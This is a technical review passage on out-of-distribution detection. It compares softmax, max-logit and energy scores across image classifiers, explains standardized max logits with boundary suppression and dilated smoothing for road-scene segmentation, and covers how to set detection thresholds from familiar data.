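Shijo and colleagues kept the training classes fixed and varied the network, testing six ImageNet-1K networks from a public library on the same six sets of unexpected images. The table gives the average AUROC followed by the average FPR95. Shijo and colleagues don't say which inputs they count as positives in FPR95, so the FPR95 figures can be compared with one another but not with those from other studies.

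| Network | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 75.7 / 77.8 | 74.8 / 80.3 | 73.9 / 86.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77.6 / 75.0 | 83.2 / 66.4 | 83.6 / 64.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 81.9 / 56.8 | 79.1 / 55.9 | 76.0 / 63.7 |
| Vision Transformer | 85.9 / 45.2 | 83.2 / 39.9 | 81.4 / 40.9 |
| Swin Transformer | 83.7 / 54.2 | 83.6 / 47.9 | 82.2 / 48.7 |
| Eva | 88.0 / 40.9 | 87.6 / 36.6 | 86.9 / 34.8 |

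Softmax confidence has the best FPR95 on ResNet-50d, energy has the best on MobileNetV3 and Eva, and max-logit has the best on the other three networks. Softmax confidence has the best AUROC on every network except MobileNetV3, even though there are 1,000 classes and the dilution argument implies that it should do badly with that many. On the Swin Transformer, max-logit cuts FPR95 by more than six points compared with softmax confidence, but its AUROC is slightly lower. The best score for the same network and images can therefore depend on whether AUROC or FPR95 is used to compare them.

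Shijo and colleagues attribute the differences between networks to the logits below the largest one. Higher values for these logits make an image seem less familiar under softmax confidence and more familiar under the energy score, but have no effect on max-logit. Which treatment helps depends on how the network's lower logits change on unexpected images. The researchers sorted each image's logits and measured how well the logit at each rank separated familiar from unexpected images. On ResNet-50d, the 350th-largest logit separated them about as well as the largest did, but on Eva it barely separated them at all.

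They also put the logits on a common scale and built a score from the largest logit plus or minus the average of all the others. Subtracting the average worked better on ResNet-50d, and adding it worked better on MobileNetV3. This fits with the success of softmax confidence on ResNet-50d and energy on MobileNetV3. The match isn't exact, though, because this experiment weights all 999 other logits equally, whereas the exponentials in the softmax and energy formulas give more weight to the higher ones. The experiment also doesn't explain why the networks differ.

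On ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found that max-logit and energy beat softmax confidence by more than four points of far-OOD AUROC, but on ResNet-50d, Shijo and colleagues found that softmax confidence did better than both. The architecture is probably not the whole reason, because ResNet-50d is a slightly modified ResNet-50 and the two networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet-1K (77.2% and 76.2%). The studies share three sets of unexpected images, but Shijo and colleagues used three more, so the images may account for some of the reversal. The two networks also came from different libraries, and differences in training may account for the rest.

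Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied this dependence with 22 scores. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch on four small or medium-sized datasets, and fine-tuned a Vision Transformer that already had general training on images. They varied the training method and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Their main measure, AUGRC, tracks errors among accepted inputs as the system accepts more of them, so it isn't interchangeable with AUROC. They reported groups of scores whose differences were not statistically significant, rather than a single best score.

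On VGG-13, energy and max-logit were consistently among the best scores for near-OOD images. For images less similar to the training data, other scores did better. Most of these use the network's features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Energy was still competitive at medium distances. On the fine-tuned transformer, no single kind of score was best for near-OOD images, and mostly feature-based scores were best for images less similar to the training data. Softmax confidence was among the best scores on both networks for finding ordinary mistakes on familiar images.

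The researchers connect these changes to the geometry of the features. During training, the features of each class often gather tightly around their average, and these averages line up with the weights of the last layer, a pattern called neural collapse. Neural collapse was much stronger in the VGG-13 networks than in the fine-tuned transformers, and networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of scores.

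It would be convenient to choose the best score for a new network by measuring its geometry, without needing any unexpected images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this by fitting a predictor to VGG-13 networks and applying it to ResNet-18 networks. The predictor chose a shortlist of about 8 of the 22 scores for each network. The best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did. But when the choice was only among scores computed from the outputs, such as softmax confidence, max-logit and energy, random shortlists of the same size did as well. Random shortlists also did as well when all the scores were considered on 47 ImageNet networks. So there is currently no evidence that these measurements could replace a direct comparison of the three scores.

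### How much the classifier matters

The choice of score can matter less than how well the classifier is trained. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.95 between classifiers' accuracy on familiar classes and their AUROC for detecting new ones. They tested softmax confidence and two versions of a more elaborate method on small benchmarks.

They then trained a small network for longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements, and tested it on the same benchmarks. In each benchmark, the network trains on some of the classes and the rest serve as unexpected inputs. The table gives the AUROC from earlier work, after better training, and after also replacing softmax confidence with max-logit.

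| Benchmark | Softmax, earlier training | Softmax, better training | Max-logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 |

Better training added about 14 points on average over the six benchmarks, and changing the score added a further 1.7. On TinyImageNet, changing the score added only 0.3. Papers that combine a new score with a better-trained network can therefore easily credit the score with gains that came from the training.

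Vaze and colleagues attribute max-logit's advantage to the magnitude of the feature vectors. Earlier researchers had noticed that this magnitude tends to be smaller for new classes. Feature vectors with smaller magnitudes usually produce smaller logits, because the last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights. Max-logit keeps information about magnitude, much of which the softmax removes.

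Accuracy and detection are less closely correlated across different network designs than within one design. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 new classes semantically close to the training classes and 1,000 further away. Across several kinds of network, the correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was almost exactly 1 for both. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 but not noticeably better at detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50 networks with different training recipes. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original recipe, but fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy further through strong regularisation, such as blending training images together.

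Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy is a good sign for detection, but detection still needs to be tested directly. A new training recipe can make the network classify more accurately but make the scores worse at detecting unexpected inputs. It can also change which score works best, so the scores need to be compared again after retraining.

Vaze and colleagues also showed how much the choice of new classes matters. With max-logit, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 78.7% for new classes distant from the training classes and 72.8% for close ones. On a set of bird species, the figures were 88.3% and 79.3%. Increasing the number of randomly chosen new ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. A small test set with the right kinds of unexpected object may therefore be more informative than a large set of whatever is available.

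### Vision-language models

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. Users can turn it into a classifier without further training by giving it the class names as text. CLIP compares the image with each class name, and the similarities serve as logits. The same formulas then give softmax confidence and max-logit.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP in this way on ImageNet-1K, along with a network of similar size trained on ImageNet. CLIP was much better at detecting far-OOD images, including when the familiar images were corrupted or drawn in another style. For near-OOD images the results were mixed. The researchers thought it was too early to draw a conclusion, because most detectors didn't work with CLIP and the only one designed for it was equivalent to softmax confidence. In the same tests, a linear classifier on the features of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels,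 did better than the ordinary ImageNet network in every case.

The ranking of scores in an ordinary classifier may not carry over to CLIP. CLIP scales its image and text vectors to length one before comparing them, so its logits don't depend on the length of the image's features. If max-logit's advantage comes from feature length, as Vaze and colleagues suggest, it won't have that advantage in CLIP.

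"Unexpected" also has a different meaning for a model like CLIP, which was trained on captioned images of a vast range of objects. An image of an object outside the list of class names may still closely resemble many of CLIP's training images, and the detector has to identify that no name on the list fits. This is useful, but success at it doesn't show that the detector would detect a kind of object absent from the training images.

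Pretraining caused a similar confusion in earlier work. Some researchers had claimed that Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K made unexpected images easy to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with CIFAR-10, which served as the unexpected set in some of those tests. On Species, a dataset they built to avoid this overlap, the transformer did no better than the ResNet. The transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested had a similar advantage, because its pretraining included some of the classes they used as unexpected.

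### Familiar objects in the unexpected images

Some images in a test set may also be wrongly labelled as unexpected. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found severe problems with most of the sets commonly used to test ImageNet-1K networks. In some sets, more than half of the images showed one of the 1,000 known classes. Sets made for open-set recognition, the closely related task that Vaze and colleagues studied, also had problems.

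A simple calculation shows how badly this distorts the results. Let $c$ be the share of "unexpected" images that really show known classes, and suppose that these images score like any other familiar image. A detector then orders a pair correctly only half the time when the unexpected image is one of them. If $A$ is the AUROC on the truly unexpected images, the reported AUROC is

$$A_{\text{reported}} = (1 - c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

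If half of the images show known classes ($c = 0.5$), a perfect detector has a reported AUROC of 75%. Differences between scores also shrink, so a real advantage of two points appears as one.

Mislabelled images also raise FPR95. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images should also accept about 95% of the familiar images mislabelled as unexpected. At $c = 0.5$, this gives an FPR95 of about 48%, even if the detector rejects every truly unexpected image.

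Contamination also penalises stronger networks more. If a supposedly unexpected photograph of a kitchen contains a toaster, a known class, a strong network may recognise it and give the image a high score. The test counts this as an error, but it would reward a weaker network that missed the toaster and gave the image a low score.

Mislabelled images may affect some of the results above. One of the two near-OOD sets that Zhang and colleagues used for ImageNet was SSB-hard, which comes from Vaze and colleagues' work on open-set recognition, so mislabelling may partly explain the low near-OOD figures. Shijo and colleagues also used existing sets, such as Places and Textures.

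Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes, and inspected every image to make sure it contained no known object. ImageNet-OOD is a larger, also manually curated alternative, with 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Both sets are for ImageNet-1K, so the images would need to be checked again for a network with other classes. According to a note in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, the original researchers computed each measure separately for every class and averaged the results, which gives slightly different figures from treating all the images as one set. Comparisons on NINCO should use the same averaging.

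### Choosing without the final test set

All three scores use the same logits, so the user can save the logits once for each image and compare the scores with little extra computation. It is harder to find suitable unexpected images and to keep the images used to choose the score separate from those later used to measure its performance.

The validation and test sets must contain different unexpected classes as well as different images. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, tested methods that used some unexpected classes during training. Most worked well on new images of those classes but tended to do poorly on unexpected classes that hadn't appeared in training. Choosing between three fixed scores leaves much less room for overfitting than training a network does, but the same kind of error is possible. If the unexpected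 images in both sets all show dogs, the test can't reveal that the chosen score works badly for fish.

Zhang and colleagues followed this principle in their benchmark. For the CIFAR networks, their validation set contains 1,000 images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test sets. For ImageNet, they used 1,763 validation images from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the far-OOD test sets. The validation and test images from this collection have different classes but the same style, and the validation set contains no objects chosen for their similarity to the ImageNet classes. On ImageNet-200, max-logit did better than softmax confidence for far-OOD images and worse for near-OOD ones, so a validation set of only far-OOD images would tend to favour max-logit even for a system that mainly had to detect near-OOD objects.

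If no unexpected images are available, artificial ones can be used instead, such as blends of two training images, but this is risky. When Shijo and colleagues used artificial inputs to set up their score, the result depended heavily on how they made them. On ResNet-50d, the score had an AUROC of 78.9% with blended images, but only 51.4%, close to guessing, with random feature vectors unlike those of the training data. Real images are preferable, even if there are only a few hundred.

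A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the measure before looking at any results. If the system will have to keep 95% of familiar inputs, use the share of unexpected inputs that it accepts at that point. If the threshold will vary, AUROC is more suitable.
2. Collect unexpected images of the kinds that the system is likely to meet. Include some that closely resemble the known classes and some that plainly differ, and keep the two groups separate.
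3. Look through these images and remove any that show a known class. If there are too many to inspect, check a random sample and estimate the share of mislabelled ones. For a network with general training, find out as far as possible whether that training included the same objects.
4. Divide the unexpected images by class into a validation set and a final test set. If possible, use a different source for each.
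5. Hold out familiar images that the network didn't train on, and divide them in the same way. Include known objects in poor light, bad weather or whatever other conditions the system will face.
6. Compute softmax confidence, max-logit and the energy score at $T = 1$ on the validation set. Look at each group of unexpected images separately as well as the average.
7. Estimate how much the differences could vary by chance. Several training runs are ideal. With only one network, repeatedly resample the unexpected classes and recompute the measure each time. It is better to resample classes than single images, because images of the same class tend to succeed or fail together.
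8. Choose the score that does best on the measure from step 1. If the differences are no larger than the chance variation, use max-logit.

Max-logit is a reasonable default because it's rarely the worst choice. In Shijo and colleagues' results, it was never last of the three scores on any of the six networks, by either measure, and it had the lowest average FPR95. This makes sense because it doesn't rely on an assumption about what the other logits mean. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it came last only for near-OOD images on CIFAR-10, by less than 0.1 points. It also has no temperature to set. The case for preferring it to softmax confidence is much stronger for a multi-label network.

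The final test set should be used only once, after the score has been chosen. Reporting results for all three scores on it is fine and useful to readers. But if someone switches to another score after seeing those results, the test images have served as validation images, and an unbiased estimate of the new score's performance will require images from new classes.

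## Standardising the max-logit in a segmentation network

A detector can compute the max-logit at every pixel of a street scene and compare it with a single threshold. Jung and colleagues found that a single threshold doesn't suit every class the network can predict, because each predicted class has its own typical range of max-logits.

Ordinary training doesn't prevent top logits from differing between classes, because only the differences between a pixel's logits affect the loss. A network can therefore correctly classify a road pixel with a top logit of 12 and a pixel on a train with a top logit of 6, as long as the other logits are low enough in each case.

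In *Standardized Max Logits [Eng]*, his own explanation of the method, Jung plots a network's scores on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of real driving scenes with 37 types of small unexpected obstacle, such as boxes. The max-logits vary a lot between classes, and familiar and unexpected pixels share a wide range of values. Standardising the scores by class greatly reduces this overlap.

### Computing the standardised score

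The method needs a mean and a standard deviation for each class, which come from one pass over the training images. Let $M_i$ be the max-logit of training pixel $i$, and $\hat y_i$ the class that the network predicts for it. If the network predicts class $c$ for $N_c$ pixels, then

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = c} M_i, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i = c} (M_i - \mu_c)^2$$

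The standardised max-logit (SML) of a new pixel with max-logit $M$ and predicted class $\hat y$ is

$$\text{SML} = \frac{M - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

An SML of −1 means the max-logit is one standard deviation below the mean for the predicted class. The formula for $\sigma_c$ in Jung's explanation lacks the square root, so code that copies it exactly would divide by the variance and could rank pixels differently.

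The sums group training pixels by predicted label rather than true label. If the network misclassifies part of a bus as a train, those pixels count towards the train statistics. This matches how the detector works later, when it has only the predicted label and must score every pixel classified as train. However, misclassified pixels probably tend to have low max-logits, so they lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, which makes the detector less likely to flag pixels in classes that the network often confuses.

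Computing each class's max-logit mean and standard deviation from the training images is convenient, but the network has fitted those images closely, and its max-logits may be lower on new scenes. The SMLs of pixels from known classes would then average below zero, perhaps by more in some classes than in others. With enough held-out images, one can check this by computing the mean SML for each class and, if necessary, take the statistics from part of the held-out set instead.

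The sums can also lose precision in 32-bit floating point. A counter that adds 1 at a time stops increasing at 16,777,216, the number of pixels in eight images of 2048 by 1024. Double precision avoids the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose the road class has a mean max-logit of 12 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the train class has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

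| Pixel | Predicted class | Max-logit | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical road | road | 12 | 0 |
| Obstacle | road | 9 | −2 |
| Typical train | train | 6 | 0 |
| Dimly lit train | train | 4 | −1 |

The obstacle has a higher max-logit than either train pixel, so it looks more familiar. A detector could flag it only with a threshold above 9. If the max-logits in each class follow a normal distribution, that threshold would flag at least 93% of real train pixels, but only about 2% of road pixels would be below 9. The SML correctly ranks the obstacle as the least familiar.

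The result depends on the label the network gives the obstacle. If the network labelled the same obstacle a train, again with a max-logit of 9, its SML would be +1.5, so it would look more familiar than a typical train.

### One threshold in place of many

A detector that flags pixels with an SML below $t$ is flagging those for which

$$M < \mu_c + t\,\sigma_c$$

Standardising gives each class its own max-logit threshold. With $t = -1.5$, the threshold is 9.75 for road and 3 for train, so the detector flags the obstacle and accepts both train pixels. The user sets only $t$, and changing it moves all the class thresholds together.

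Standardising never changes the order of two pixels with the same predicted class, because it subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the same standard deviation. If a patch of real road has a lower max-logit than an obstacle that the network classifies as road, the standardised max-logit still ranks the road as more unexpected than the obstacle. Any improvement over the max-logit must therefore come from comparisons between pixels with different predicted classes.

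A common threshold gives every class the same false alarm rate only if the standardised scores have the same distribution in every class. Matching the mean and standard deviation doesn't ensure this. Take three classes whose scores all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with $t = -2$:

- If the scores are normally distributed, the detector flags 2.3% of familiar pixels.
- If they have a long lower tail (an exponential distribution turned to face downwards), it flags 5.0%.
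- If they have a long upper tail (an ordinary exponential distribution, shifted to mean 0), it flags none, because no familiar pixel is more than one standard deviation below the mean. An obstacle at −1.5 would be below every familiar pixel in that class, and the detector would still accept it.

In segmentation, each class's max-logits seem likely to have a long lower tail, because the pixels assigned to a class include mistakes and uncertain pixels at the edges of objects. One response is to use statistics that are less affected by extreme values. *SAFe* (2026), which detects unknown objects using the density of a network's features, scales its score maps by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) because outliers would bias the mean and variance. It scales whole maps rather than individual classes, but the same substitution would work in the SML formula. This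 would protect the estimates from a few extreme pixels, but a skewed distribution would stay skewed.

Using a percentile of each class's scores as its threshold avoids assumptions about the shape of their distribution. Guarrera and colleagues set each class's threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images given that label. However, percentiles need more data than means and standard deviations. With 20 examples of a class, the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on the lowest one or two scores, while the mean and standard deviation use all 20. Guarrera and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since real datasets often have very few examples of some classes.

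In segmentation, a class can be rare even if it has many pixels. Suppose the training images contain ten trains, each with 100,000 pixels. The pixels of one train share the same lighting, distance and paint, so the million pixels are closer to ten independent observations. If the average max-logit varies between trains with a standard deviation of 2, the estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.6, and an estimate of the standard deviation from ten values could easily be wrong by a quarter. The objects in each class are therefore worth counting as well as the pixels. A standard remedy for rare classes is to move their estimates part of the way towards the average over all classes.

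### Boundary suppression

Standardising leaves many false alarms at the borders between predicted classes. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) found false alarms along these borders with both softmax confidence and max-logit. At the edge of a car, for example, two classes are plausible, and the max-logit tends to be low even though both objects are familiar.

Jung and colleagues replace the scores near each border with scores from slightly further away. The method works as follows:

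1. Mark a band 8 pixels wide along every border between predicted labels, with 4 pixels on each side.
2. For each pixel in the band, look at the 3×3 square around it. Average the scores of any pixels in the square that are outside the band, and give the pixel that average. If there are none, keep its old score.
3. Narrow the band by 2 pixels, one on each side, and repeat. The four iterations use widths of 8, 6, 4 and 2.

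The table shows invented scores for five pixels on the road side of a straight border. Every row of the image is the same, so the average is the score of the next pixel outwards.

| After band width | 5 pixels away | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3.0 |
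| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A threshold of −1.5 would give two false alarms at the start and none at the end. The repetition is necessary because each pass with a 3×3 square reaches only one pixel further.

Published descriptions of the band's width differ. Jung's explanation defines the band as all pixels within distance $r$ of a different label and starts with $r = 8$, which would mean 8 pixels on each side. The band would then shrink by two pixels per side in each iteration, faster than the 3×3 average can fill it. *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* explains that the width should fall by one pixel per side, as in the version above.

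Boundary suppression can also hide an obstacle. If a thin object lies beside the kerb and the network labels it as road, the object may be entirely inside the boundary band. The method then replaces the object's low scores with those of the road next to it.

### Dilated smoothing

Small false alarms also occur away from borders, for example on a stain or a patch of worn paint. The last step replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, using a Gaussian kernel that gives most weight to the centre. The kernel has 7×7 positions with a dilation of 6, so it samples every sixth pixel in each direction. Its 49 samples cover a square 37 pixels wide, compared with 7 pixels for an ordinary 7×7 kernel.

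The effect depends on the size of the low-scoring region. Suppose the surroundings have a score of 0 and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of one kernel position, which gives the centre about 16% of the weight.

| Region with a score of −4 | Scores after smoothing |
|---|---|
| Single pixel | −0.6 |
| Square, 10 pixels wide | −0.6 to −1.6 |
| Square, 20 pixels wide | −1.9 in the corners, −2.4 to −3.5 elsewhere |

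With a threshold of −2, smoothing removes the single pixel, as intended, and keeps most of the larger square, but it also removes the entire 10-pixel square. Jung acknowledges that dilated smoothing can remove small obstacles along with false alarms. This matters on a road because a small region in the image may be a large, distant object that the vehicle would ideally detect early.

### How much each step adds

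Jung and colleagues tested the steps on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, using a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network trained on Cityscapes street scenes. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of unexpected ones. All figures are percentages.

| Score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 18.77 | 38.13 |
| SML | 27.61 | 15.46 |
| SML with both spatial steps | 36.55 | 14.53 |

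Standardising produced almost all of the improvement in FPR95. It can't reorder pixels within a predicted class, so the fall of nearly 23 points must come entirely from putting the classes on a common scale. This is strong evidence that the classes were misaligned in this network.

The spatial steps improved AP by about nine points, as much as standardising did, but reduced FPR95 by less than one point. This is plausible because unexpected pixels are rare in these images, and AP falls sharply when even a few familiar pixels have some of the lowest scores. These scattered false alarms barely change FPR95, which counts them as a share of all familiar pixels.

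When Jung and colleagues applied the same two spatial steps to unstandardised max-logits, the results got worse. They argue that the steps need scores with the same meaning in every class. In the worked example, an equal average of a typical road pixel (12) and a typical train pixel (6) gives 9, the same as the obstacle's score, although both pixels are familiar. Their SML values are both 0, and so is the average. This explains the problem with smoothing, which mixes scores across borders, but explains less about boundary suppression, which mostly copies scores from the same side.

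*Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* also shows how the settings affect the full method. Varying the number of boundary iterations from one to five had little effect, with AP staying between 36.26% and 36.55%. Dilation had a larger effect. AP rose from 33.25% with a dilation of 1 (no gaps between samples) to a peak of 36.55% with 6, then fell to 35.64% with 10.

The researchers chose both settings by their AP on the images used in the ablation, so 36.55% is slightly optimistic. Neighbouring settings gave almost the same result, which suggests the bias is small for this dataset. The best dilation could be quite different for another camera or image size, because the kernel covers a fixed number of pixels. The supplement wrongly calls AP invariant to data imbalance, but this error doesn't affect comparisons between settings on one set of images.

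The spatial steps also account for most of the added running time, at 13.61 milliseconds per image compared with 0.87 for standardising. A system with little time to spare could use SML alone and keep nearly all of the improvement in FPR95.

### Dependence on the network

The other limitation Jung names is that the method depends on how the segmentation network was trained, because training determines the distribution of the max-logits. *Supplementary for Standardized Max Logits* gives results with two more networks, which show how large this effect can be. The table gives AP followed by FPR95, on the same validation images. Segmentation accuracy is the mean intersection over union.

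| Network | Segmentation accuracy | Softmax confidence | Max-logit | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientPS | 79.3 | 1.46 / 61.03 | 3.83 / 48.75 | 5.93 / 21.93 |
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNeSt | 79.1 | 7.89 / 57.67 | 22.58 / 51.12 | 31.38 / 30.37 |

The two networks segment familiar scenes equally well, but the full method has an AP of only 5.93% on EfficientPS, compared with 31.38% on the other network. Plain max-logit on the other network also has a much higher AP than the full method on EfficientPS. The ranking depends on the measure, however, because with the full method EfficientPS has the lower FPR95. The method improved both measures on both networks, but it can't make up for logits that separate unexpected objects poorly.

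Standardising doesn't always help. On a different road dataset, *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) reports a slightly higher AUROC for SML than for max-logit, but a slightly lower AP.

Newer segmentation networks can use the same formula once they have a score for each class at each pixel. *Prior2Former* (2025) applies it as a baseline to Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole regions and then assigns classes to them. The class means and standard deviations must be recomputed for each network because they describe that network's logits.

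### Class-wise scores for energy and for image classifiers

The energy score can replace the max-logit in the SML formulas. For a network with 19 classes, the two differ by at most $\log 19 \approx 2.9$ at $T = 1$, and by much less where one class dominates. Standardised energy should therefore behave much like SML on confident pixels and differ mainly where several classes are plausible, as often happens at borders.

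Class-wise standardising differs from putting a whole score map on a common scale. In *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Zhang, Huang and Cao (2026) standardise pixel energy with one mean and one standard deviation for all classes, so that they can combine it with a second score on a different scale. For energy alone, this leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, so it can't correct differences between classes. *TriScore* (2026) instead subtracts each class's mean logit before computing the energy.

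In image classifiers, Guarrera and colleagues found the same unevenness with both max-logit and energy. They set one threshold to accept 95% of familiar images overall. On an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, the max-logit detector accepted 100% of the images in some classes but only 72.9% in the worst one. The energy detector's lowest acceptance rate was 69.7%. Separate thresholds raised both minimums to 90.0%.

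The benefit is probably smaller on new images, because the researchers seem to have set the thresholds and measured the acceptance rates on the same images. On a CIFAR-10 network, separate thresholds gave acceptance rates with a standard deviation of only 0.03 points between classes. If the thresholds had come from other images, chance alone should have produced a standard deviation of about 0.7 points with 1,000 test images per class.

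Spreading false alarms more evenly across classes doesn't necessarily improve detection. On the ImageNet network, separate thresholds increased the share of unexpected images accepted from 57% to 65% for the max-logit detector and from 58% to 66% for the energy detector. On two CIFAR-100 networks, they reduced these shares by two or three points. The outcome depends on which labels the network gives to unexpected inputs. If it labels most of them as road, the best detector would be stricter about road than about other classes. SML can't make that adjustment, because its statistics contain no information about unexpected inputs.

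A later method for classifiers standardises the features instead of the logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, record the mean and standard deviation of every feature for each class. For a new image, let $f_j$ be the value of feature $j$, and let $m_j$ and $d_j$ be that feature's mean and standard deviation for the predicted class. They measure how many standard deviations each feature is from its mean, add these distances up and divide the max-logit by the total:

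$$G = M \Big/ \sum_j \frac{|f_j - m_j|}{d_j}$$

The score $G$ is low if the max-logit is low or if the features are unusual for the predicted class. An unexpected image can therefore get a low score even when its max-logit is typical, which can't happen with SML. In one of their examples, the network labels an unknown shark as a hammerhead, but the shark's features are much further from the hammerhead averages than a real hammerhead's are. Unlike Jung and colleagues, they compute the statistics from only the correctly classified training images, to reduce the influence of mislabelled ones.

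Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the method reached an AUROC of 91% on NINCO with a large Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, compared with 83% for softmax confidence and 79% for max-logit. Its performance was also more even across classes. But the method adds information from the features as well as class-wise statistics, so these results don't show how much standardising by class contributes.

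They also tested whether the features of each class follow a normal distribution. On the Vision Transformer, the test rejected normality for 2.79% of the distributions, which they consider consistent with 95% confidence. But their correction for multiple tests makes even one rejection unlikely if all the distributions are normal, so some clearly aren't. The method still worked well on the Vision Transformer. It did worse on DenseNet-121, where the test rejected normality for 8.27% of the distributions, but DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks they tested, so the shape of the distributions may not be the cause.

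van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, tested GHOST and max-logit again with five ways of training a classifier. Scores that use the magnitude of the features, including both of these, did better than the others after ordinary training. They did not combine well with training methods that use examples of unknown objects to teach the network to give such objects small features. When those examples resembled known classes, the features of the known classes shrank too, and scores that rely on magnitude made the resulting loss of performance worse.

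## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms

AUROC and average precision summarise a score's performance over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use a single threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review, criticises road-scene benchmarks for relying mainly on measures that need no threshold and, where one is needed, for choosing the best one using labelled unexpected objects, which a deployed system rarely has many of. The review also warns that small changes in the threshold can affect performance considerably.

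Familiar inputs are easier to collect than unexpected ones and, as *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out, they are enough to set a threshold with a tolerable false alarm rate. Estimating how many unexpected inputs the detector will miss at that threshold requires examples of unexpected inputs.

### Reading the threshold from familiar data

A careful procedure for setting the threshold goes like this:

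1. Fix everything that affects the score, including the network, the preprocessing, the temperature and, for SML, the class statistics and any smoothing.
2. Compute the scores of $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training or in choosing the score. These are the calibration inputs.
3. Choose a false alarm rate $\alpha$. To keep 95% of familiar inputs, $\alpha$ is 5%.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $k = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$ as the threshold. Flag any later input that scores below it.
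5. Measure the false alarm rate on a second set of familiar inputs.

With 999 scores and an $\alpha$ of 5%, $k$ is 50, so the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. With fewer than 19 scores, $k$ is zero and the detector can't flag anything. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which is about detecting deliberately manipulated images, uses the same rule with the sign of the score reversed.

A threshold set on training images is usually too high, because the network has fitted those images closely and tends to score them higher than new images of the same kind. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. When the target was 10% false alarms, thresholds set on training data produced 19.4% and thresholds set on held-out data produced 10.0%. The detectors in that study score a network's features,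 so the gap may be different for max-logit or energy.

A constant correction may not fix such a threshold. When Balachandran adjusted for a change in the average of the features, the gap didn't close at all. Adjusting for their spread as well closed about three-quarters of it, but that used information a deployed system wouldn't have.

Low numerical precision can also distort the quantile. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, so many inputs may share the same score. If many inputs tie at the threshold, the detector keeps or flags all of them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) recommends using higher precision or adding a little random noise to break the ties.

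### How many familiar inputs are enough

Two people who follow this procedure with different calibration images will get different thresholds. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state how much the true false alarm rate varies as a result. If the inputs are independent and the scores have no ties, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For a 5% target, this gives:

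| Calibration inputs | Average false alarm rate | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95% | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.00% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.00% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

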